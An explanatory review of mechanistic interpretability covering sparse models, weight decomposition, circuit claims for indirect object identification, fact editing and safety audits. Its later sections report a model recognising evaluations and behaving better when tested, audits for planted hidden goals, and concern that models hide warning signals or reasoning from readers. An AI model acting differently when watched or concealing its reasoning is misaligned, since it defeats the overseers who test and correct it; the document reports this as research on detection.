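Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. With a fixed number of neurons, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model improves both circuit size and prediction, but Gao and colleagues have found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. Interpreting each of the three circuits they studied closely still took about a day of a researcher's time, even though they had chosen circuits that seemed simple.

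Studying a sparse model also leaves open how an existing dense model does the same task. Gao and colleagues try to connect the two with bridges, small networks that translate one model's activations into the other's before every attention layer and MLP block. They train the bridges and the sparse model together, and test combinations that mix layers from both models. These mixed models should give nearly the same output as the dense one.

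They then changed a single channel of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information in ways a bridge can translate. They are weaker evidence that the dense model has the same circuit, because changing one activation does not test the connections that produced it. Gao and colleagues describe the work on bridges as preliminary, and suggest training a sparse model only on a narrow, especially important subject, such as deception, to save compute.

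### Splitting weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights of an existing model. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the idea on toy models, and Bushnaq and colleagues later applied it to a small language model with a version called VPD. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

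Each piece responds to one direction in its input, V, and writes along one direction in its output, U. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can represent mechanisms in superposition. For every token, a second network estimates the importance g of each piece, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). The method then multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1, and checks whether the model's output changes. Training minimises

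divergence from the original output + number of important pieces + penalty for frequent use + size of the remainder

with a weight on each term. The penalty for frequent use discourages a piece from combining unrelated mechanisms. The remainder is whatever the pieces fail to capture of the original matrix. Unlike the error term of a feature circuit, it must be removable without changing the output, so the explanation can't depend on it.

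The values of m matter most for the boundary. An ordinary faithfulness test removes everything outside the circuit at once, whereas VPD requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is fully or partly removed. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training uses random ones and ones found by an optimiser to change the output as much as possible.

The toy network from the section on complexity shows the difference. Units v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, as do v₄ and v₅. The unit v₁ gives the right output by itself, but not when only one unit of either pair is also present. Under the stricter rule, all five units count as important because removing any one of them from the full network changes its output, and only v₆ is unimportant. The rule picks out a single set of units, while the usual test accepts 16 different circuits. Eight of these contain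 v₁, and the other eight leave it out and combine exactly one of v₂ and v₃ with exactly one of v₄ and v₅. The rule would not give a unique answer for redundant units. If either A or B can do a job alone, a decomposition can mark A as important and B as removable, or the reverse.

### What the decomposition found

Bushnaq and colleagues split a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into about 10,000 pieces, an average of 205 of which mattered for any one token. Allowing up to eight times as many pieces barely changed the number used, so the method seems to avoid feature splitting.

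Many pieces had an obvious role, such as responding to conjunctions, and most of those in the attention layers spanned several heads. Like many models, this one has a head that attends mainly to the previous token. The decomposition traced this behaviour to a pair of pieces that also acts in other heads of the same layer. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. A circuit that contained only the previous-token head would therefore have left out part of the mechanism.

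The decomposition loses a good deal of accuracy. Keeping only the pieces with some importance raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. The central requirement, that the unimportant pieces be irrelevant in every combination, also holds only against a weak search for harmful combinations. The output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but these results are still far from showing that the requirement is met.

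The result is also not unique. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report that the best-matching pieces from two decompositions of this model, started from different random seeds, had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions.

### Decomposing parts of larger models

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the compute needed by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs. They leave the rest of each matrix as one large piece, which stays switched on for other text. For CSS, a language for styling web pages, this took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made only of those pieces behaved much like the original on CSS and failed on other languages. Many of the pieces were also active outside CSS, so removing them all would have damaged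 other abilities. The researchers had to select the pieces that rarely mattered elsewhere, and removing these harmed the model's performance on CSS while leaving its performance on other languages unchanged.

They also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Programmers usually import the Python libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd", and the model completes the import statements accordingly. The decomposition produced 248 pieces for these two prompts. When the researchers swapped the output directions within two pairs of pieces, the model called numpy "pd" and pandas "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is strong evidence for the role of those pieces, because the training had not optimised for such a swap. But two memorised phrases are an easy case, and the researchers warn that the method may miss a mechanism if another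 can do the same job.

Other groups have reached much larger models by decomposing one matrix at a time. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) did this in Qwen-3-8B, tying each piece of weight to a feature that determines when the piece is active. To test whether the pieces have a clear meaning, they asked a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the evaluating language model succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% with VPD, no better than guessing. However, their method does not require the output to be preserved under every combination of removals, and its features may well bring back the problems of splitting and absorption.

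Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones, so that each unit reads from and writes to only a few dimensions. They applied this to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. The method matched the accuracy of transcoders and VPD with less than 1% of the data they use, and its circuits usually needed fewer edges. However, Cao and colleagues consider the resulting units hard to interpret.

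The largest model decomposed by late 2026 therefore depends on what counts as a decomposition. If a single matrix is enough, the record is a model with 27 billion parameters, but in a July 2026 paper Vigouroux and Sharkey still named the 67-million-parameter model as the largest that anyone had fully decomposed with methods like VPD. GPT-2 small is larger, but the sparse factors that replaced its matrices do not have to meet VPD's requirements for removing pieces.

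### Choosing between the remedies

The table compares the remedies with ordinary component circuits. The consistency and specificity figures are Li and Subramani's results for Gemma-2-2B, and a dash marks units their study did not cover.

| Unit or model | Cost before the search | Consistency (reuse) | Specificity gap | Loss of fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | None | over 90% | −0.2% | None |
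| Neurons | None | 9.4% | 29.7% | None |
| Autoencoder features | One to three autoencoders per layer | 17.3% | 28.3% | 6% to 53% of variance left in error terms |
| Weight-sparse transformer | A new model, at 100 to 1,000 times the compute | – | – | The circuit belongs to a different model |
| VPD | A decomposition of every weight matrix | – | – | Prediction error rises from 2.71 to 2.94 |

For a large existing model, neurons are the sensible starting point, since they were as specific as features in the one direct comparison and using them requires no extra training and adds no error terms. Features are worth the extra training and error when a person has to recognise and remove a particular concept, as in the experiment with biographies. Weight-sparse models have the clearest circuits and are most useful for discovering mechanisms that researchers can then look for in dense models.

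None of the three units in Li and Subramani's comparison is both consistent and specific. VPD might do better, because its pieces can span several heads and do not multiply as the dictionary grows. To test this, researchers would need to find the important pieces for several unrelated tasks, then remove each task's pieces and measure how much performance drops on the others. The CSS experiment is a first step, and it found many shared pieces, which suggests that smaller units alone will not give every task its own circuit.

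## What a circuit can show about a mechanism

Finer units can make a circuit easier to read, but the evidence a researcher needs still depends on what they claim about it. "These heads are enough to choose the right name" is a much weaker claim than "this is how GPT-2 small chooses it". The table lists five claims, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the test each requires.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
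| The subgraph suffices | Ablate everything outside it in a stated way and compare it with the full model on new prompts |
| The model uses it | Intervene on it in the intact model, and check that its parts do the same things there as in isolation |
| It is specific to the task | Remove it and measure the harm to other tasks |
| It is the only one | Search for other circuits that pass the same tests |
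| It carries out a certain algorithm | Change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and compare the outputs |

The order is rough, because a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a circuit could carry out a well-understood algorithm and also be used for ten other tasks.

### The five claims for IOI

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient, but only for one kind of ablation, one metric and one set of prompts. The claim means little without those details, because ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the median score to well over 100%.

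A sufficient circuit may still play no such role in the model. The three-edge circuit for IOI usually chooses the right name, but it depends on head 10.7, which works against the right answer in the full model. Several interpretability methods, including causal ones, have even produced plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted social emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives. For a circuit, one alternative is that the same search would do equally well on an untrained network.

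There is better evidence that GPT-2 small uses the main heads of the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues found that the Name Mover Heads attend to the right name in ordinary runs, and that patching the paths into them changes the answer. The evidence is weaker for the eight Backup Name Mover Heads, which contribute little until someone ablates the Name Mover Heads.

Even a circuit that the model uses may not be specific to the task it was found on. In GPT-2 Medium, most of the heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit also belong to the circuit for Colored Objects, so they look more like a circuit for picking an item from a list. Comparing circuits across tasks can reveal this overlap only for the tasks that researchers include.

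The IOI circuit is not unique, at least among standalone circuits, since Chen and colleagues found pairs that shared few edges and made no errors on the test prompts. Confirming that a circuit is unique would take an exhaustive search, which is feasible only in tiny networks. A partial search that finds no second circuit is weak evidence that none exists.

The claim about an algorithm needs a different kind of experiment. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model stores the repeated name in a variable V and then outputs the other name. Take two prompts:

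- Base: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". V is "John" and the answer is "Mary".
- Source: the same sentence with Mary giving the drink. V is "Mary" and the answer is "John".

If we set V to "Mary" in the base prompt, the algorithm answers "John". The matching change in the network is to copy the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads, which supposedly carry V, from the source run into the base run. Méloux and colleagues describe the usual score for such experiments, interchange intervention accuracy:

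accuracy = (pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap) / (pairs tested)

This pair of prompts cannot show whether the heads carry the name itself or its position in the list, but a source prompt with new names could. If Alice and Bob go to the store in the source prompt and Alice gives the drink, heads that carry "the first name" should make the model avoid "Mary" in the base prompt and answer "John". Heads that carry "Alice" should not push the model toward either name.

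A circuit can get a perfect score without showing which algorithm the network uses, as with the two algorithms for XOR. The same problem arises in larger models. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses two research teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms.

Different algorithms can also give the same answers on every prompt in a dataset. The table shows what three simple rules predict after the opening "Mary and John went to the store."

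| Rest of the prompt | Cross out repeated names | Choose the rarest name | Exclude the giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John gave a drink to" | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| "Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to" | no name left | tie | Mary |
| "Mary was tired and Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to" | no name left | John | Mary |

The usual IOI sentences are all like the first row, so no number of them can tell these rules apart.

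### What belongs to a mechanism

Philosophers of biology have a similar problem. Much happens in a body while its heart pumps, and only some of it is part of the pumping mechanism. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a criterion called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the phenomenon and vice versa.

Ablation tests the first half of this criterion. To test the second half, a researcher can vary the prompt so that the model's behaviour changes, then check whether the component's activity changes too. The 12 neurons that Yavuz selected for questions about capital cities meet the first half, because setting them to zero weakened the right answer. But their activity hardly changed from one capital-city question to the next, so they fail the second half if the phenomenon is choosing the right city. They might meet it if the phenomenon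 is answering questions about capitals in general, provided that they are less active on other text.

Critics object that this makes a mechanism's boundary depend on which phenomenon the researcher chooses. For circuits, the objection seems correct but not very damaging. Zero and mean ablation can find different circuits for IOI because they test different things about the model, and each test can still have a correct result.

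Mutual manipulability is harder to apply when components are redundant. It requires that changing a component changes the behavior, and a backup head fails this test because removing it alone changes little. It also requires that changing the behavior changes the component. This second test is too easy to pass, since changing a prompt changes nearly every activation in the network to some degree, so researchers still need a threshold for how large a change counts.

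Biologists have a more useful distinction, between redundancy and degeneracy, for cases where several structures can do the same job. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Paclet and Duprat (2026) explain that redundant elements are interchangeable, like spare copies, whereas degenerate elements differ but produce the same output under some conditions. In the crab's gastric mill, which grinds its food, two circuits behaved alike under normal conditions but diverged under one disturbance and not another. Counting the structures that work cannot show whether they are redundant or degenerate, so Paclet and Duprat require testing them under conditions they were not selected for.

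The same test works for alternative circuits. If the three-edge circuit works by counting names, it should output "John" on the third prompt in the table above, even though it usually matches the full model on ordinary sentences. The comparison with biology is limited, though, because both of the crab's circuits work in a living animal, while a circuit that a search extracts from a model may never operate that way in the model itself.

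Whether two structures count as different also depends on how finely one describes them. Paclet and Duprat discuss a neuron with four inputs. If each input is strong enough to make the neuron fire, a recent review calls the inputs redundant. If they are weaker and only certain combinations make it fire, the review calls the combinations degenerate. The two cases differ only in the strengths of the connections, so the distinction holds only if those strengths count as part of the structure. Whether the first two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found count as different also depends on the level of description, because they share most of their components but few of their edges.

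### Whether an explanation has to be unique

On one view, understanding a network requires a single explanation. If a neuron computes OR in one account and AND in another, the accounts describe different steps between input and output, and someone who cannot choose between them doesn't know how the network works. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who want uniqueness should look for stricter criteria, such as causal abstraction. Under that criterion, the algorithm must account for every state of the network, and any omitted component needs a causal justification. The IOI circuit would fail because it leaves the MLP blocks unexplained, even though the model cannot do the task without them.

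Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be true of the model, and they propose qualities that make one explanation more credible than another. One is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They define it with a score,

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

and call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score. Suppose a special exception for ABBA prompts raises the log accuracy by 2 but adds 5 to the complexity. The exception lowers the score by 3, so it is a bad addition.

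Simplicity alone is an unreliable guide for choosing between explanations. The three-edge IOI circuit has far fewer parts than the 26-head circuit, but it is probably a worse account of what the model does. Simplicity also did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments.

Pragmatists ask only that an explanation allow people to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over a method for finding where a network stores a variable. Critics warned that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways, which play no part in normal runs, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied in part that its explanations still supported prediction and control. By that standard, Merullo and colleagues' account of the inhibition heads is a good one, because it allowed them to correct the model's answers about colours. That success does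 not depend on whether another circuit could also do IOI. The position's weakness is that predictions may hold only under the conditions tested, and degenerate circuits can behave differently under others.

Pluralists accept several explanations because people want them for different purposes or at different levels of detail. This view suits the circuits found by zero and mean ablation, because the two methods answer different questions. It does not help with XOR, where Méloux and colleagues fixed both the purpose and the level of detail and still found incompatible explanations. They acknowledge that a unique explanation may be impossible to reach, and note that classical mechanics has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

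How much it matters whether a circuit is unique depends on what the circuit is used for. An engineer who wants to change a behaviour needs only one place where a change works, while an auditor who wants to show that a model cannot behave in some way has to rule out every route to that behaviour.

### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that a fact should be edited in the layer that stores it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters.

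They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from a few neighbouring MLP layers of the clean run into the noisy run and measures the recovery:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

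If the probability returns to 0.462, the effect is 0.5. They then used ROME to edit one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

The tracing effect did not predict where editing worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

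This result may arise partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report the same pattern for other editing methods, metrics and models. They also tried four variants of the editing problem. Tracing helped predict success in only one, which closely matched the tracing experiment because it used the noisy prompt and promoted the true answer. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

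Tracing finds activations that carry a fact, while an edit can succeed wherever new weights can override that fact. Hase and colleagues' result therefore weakens the common argument that a successful edit confirms where a behaviour is located, because the same edit might have worked elsewhere. It does not show that tracing locates facts wrongly.

Hase and colleagues traced small groups of neighbouring MLP layers, and a full circuit might be a better guide to where to edit. Zhao and colleagues later introduced a circuit-based editing method, but its results do not settle this because its side effects on general benchmarks were about as small as ROME's.

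### Removing one behaviour

Removing a behaviour is harder than redirecting one fact. *On optimism for interpretability*, by the company Goodfire, describes the aim as tracing problems to their root causes and making "surgical edits to robustly fix them". Shared components and backup components make such edits difficult.

If the circuit for an unwanted behaviour has 20 components and 17 of them also serve other tasks, deleting all 20 would harm those tasks. Deleting only the other three would do less harm, but the behaviour may persist, especially if other components compensate. With smaller units, an engineer has more parts to choose from, as in Vigouroux and Sharkey's experiment on CSS, and adjusting shared parts slightly may do less harm than deleting them.

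In either case, the engineer has to test the edited model itself, on varied prompts that used to produce the behaviour and on unrelated tasks. Knowing the circuit helps the engineer choose an edit, but does not guarantee that the edit has removed every route to the behaviour.

### Audits that find no harmful circuit

Finding a circuit for deceiving users, and showing that the model uses it, gives an auditor good evidence of a problem, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence of safety. The prompts may not have triggered the behaviour, the scores may have missed a head with saturated attention, or the mechanism may lie in an error node that nobody can interpret.

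Repeating the audit with other methods helps only if the methods fail for different reasons. If three searches each have a 20% chance of missing a harmful circuit and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they use the same prompts and similar gradient estimates, that chance could be close to 20%. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want".

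Auditors can measure how often they find hidden goals by testing their methods on models known to have them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., Google DeepMind, December 2025) describes an experiment in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. If auditors found nine of ten planted goals, failing to find one in another model would be stronger evidence that it has none. The evidence would still be weaker for goals that arise in ordinary training, which may be harder to find than planted ones.

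Audits that describe how a system works, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, face a different problem, because two competent analysts may describe it differently. Mahale proposes a rule for when such a description is stable enough to file with a regulator. The analyst lists all the defensible settings, runs the analysis under each, and calculates π\*, the share of runs that support the most common statement. The statement is acceptable at tolerance α if

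π\* ≥ 1 − α

A generous tolerance of 20% still requires at least 80% of the runs to agree. For IOI in GPT-2 small, only 41% did. Agreement reached only 73% even for the simplest kind of statement in the study, which had two possible versions.

A circuit description should at least stay the same when analysts use different settings, since one that changes is of little use to a regulator. Agreement between analysts would not show that the description is true, because all their searches could underestimate the importance of the same attention head.

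### How research groups changed their aims

Several research groups have become less willing to make complete explanations their main goal. Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article arguing that mechanistic interpretability as a whole has failed. The team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests on today's models.

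The team was disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own. It lists obstacles including superposition, persistent autoencoder errors, and self-repair, which prevents interventions from giving clean information. It had also expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the best direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, without a complete account of the mechanism. This is a success by the pragmatic standard, but it doesn't show how much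 awareness remained or whether the method will work on later models.

The team describes reverse engineering as one bet among several and wants to judge it by results on practical tasks. At the end of 2025, reverse engineering was still a larger field than pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that it had 100 to 200 full-time-equivalent researchers, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability.

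*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal reply by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the original goal. It argues that a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, and that an understanding of mechanisms is more likely to carry over to future models. It also cites progress since the IOI study, whose circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each. Circuits in sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they pass a slightly stricter ablation test. The reply acknowledges that this comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI built the sparse models to be interpretable, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available metrics.

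A commenter on the reply doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because answering a question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in it invalidates the answer, and a human mind cannot hold that much detail. Another commenter worried more about the pragmatic approach, because training a model against a warning signal also rewards it for hiding the signal. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more hopeful. It argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

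In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire makes the even more optimistic argument that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. If this holds up, researchers would have one less reason to train autoencoders, but they would still need to explain how thousands of readable neurons combine to produce a behaviour and where a circuit made of them begins and ends. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01%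 of what happens inside the leading models.

Anthropic, whose attribution graphs were the most ambitious attempt to trace circuits in a commercial model, has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Examples include finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. One reason for the urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading its text reveals less. The team is continuing some basic research, including work that describes a model's thinking at levels other than its individual parts.
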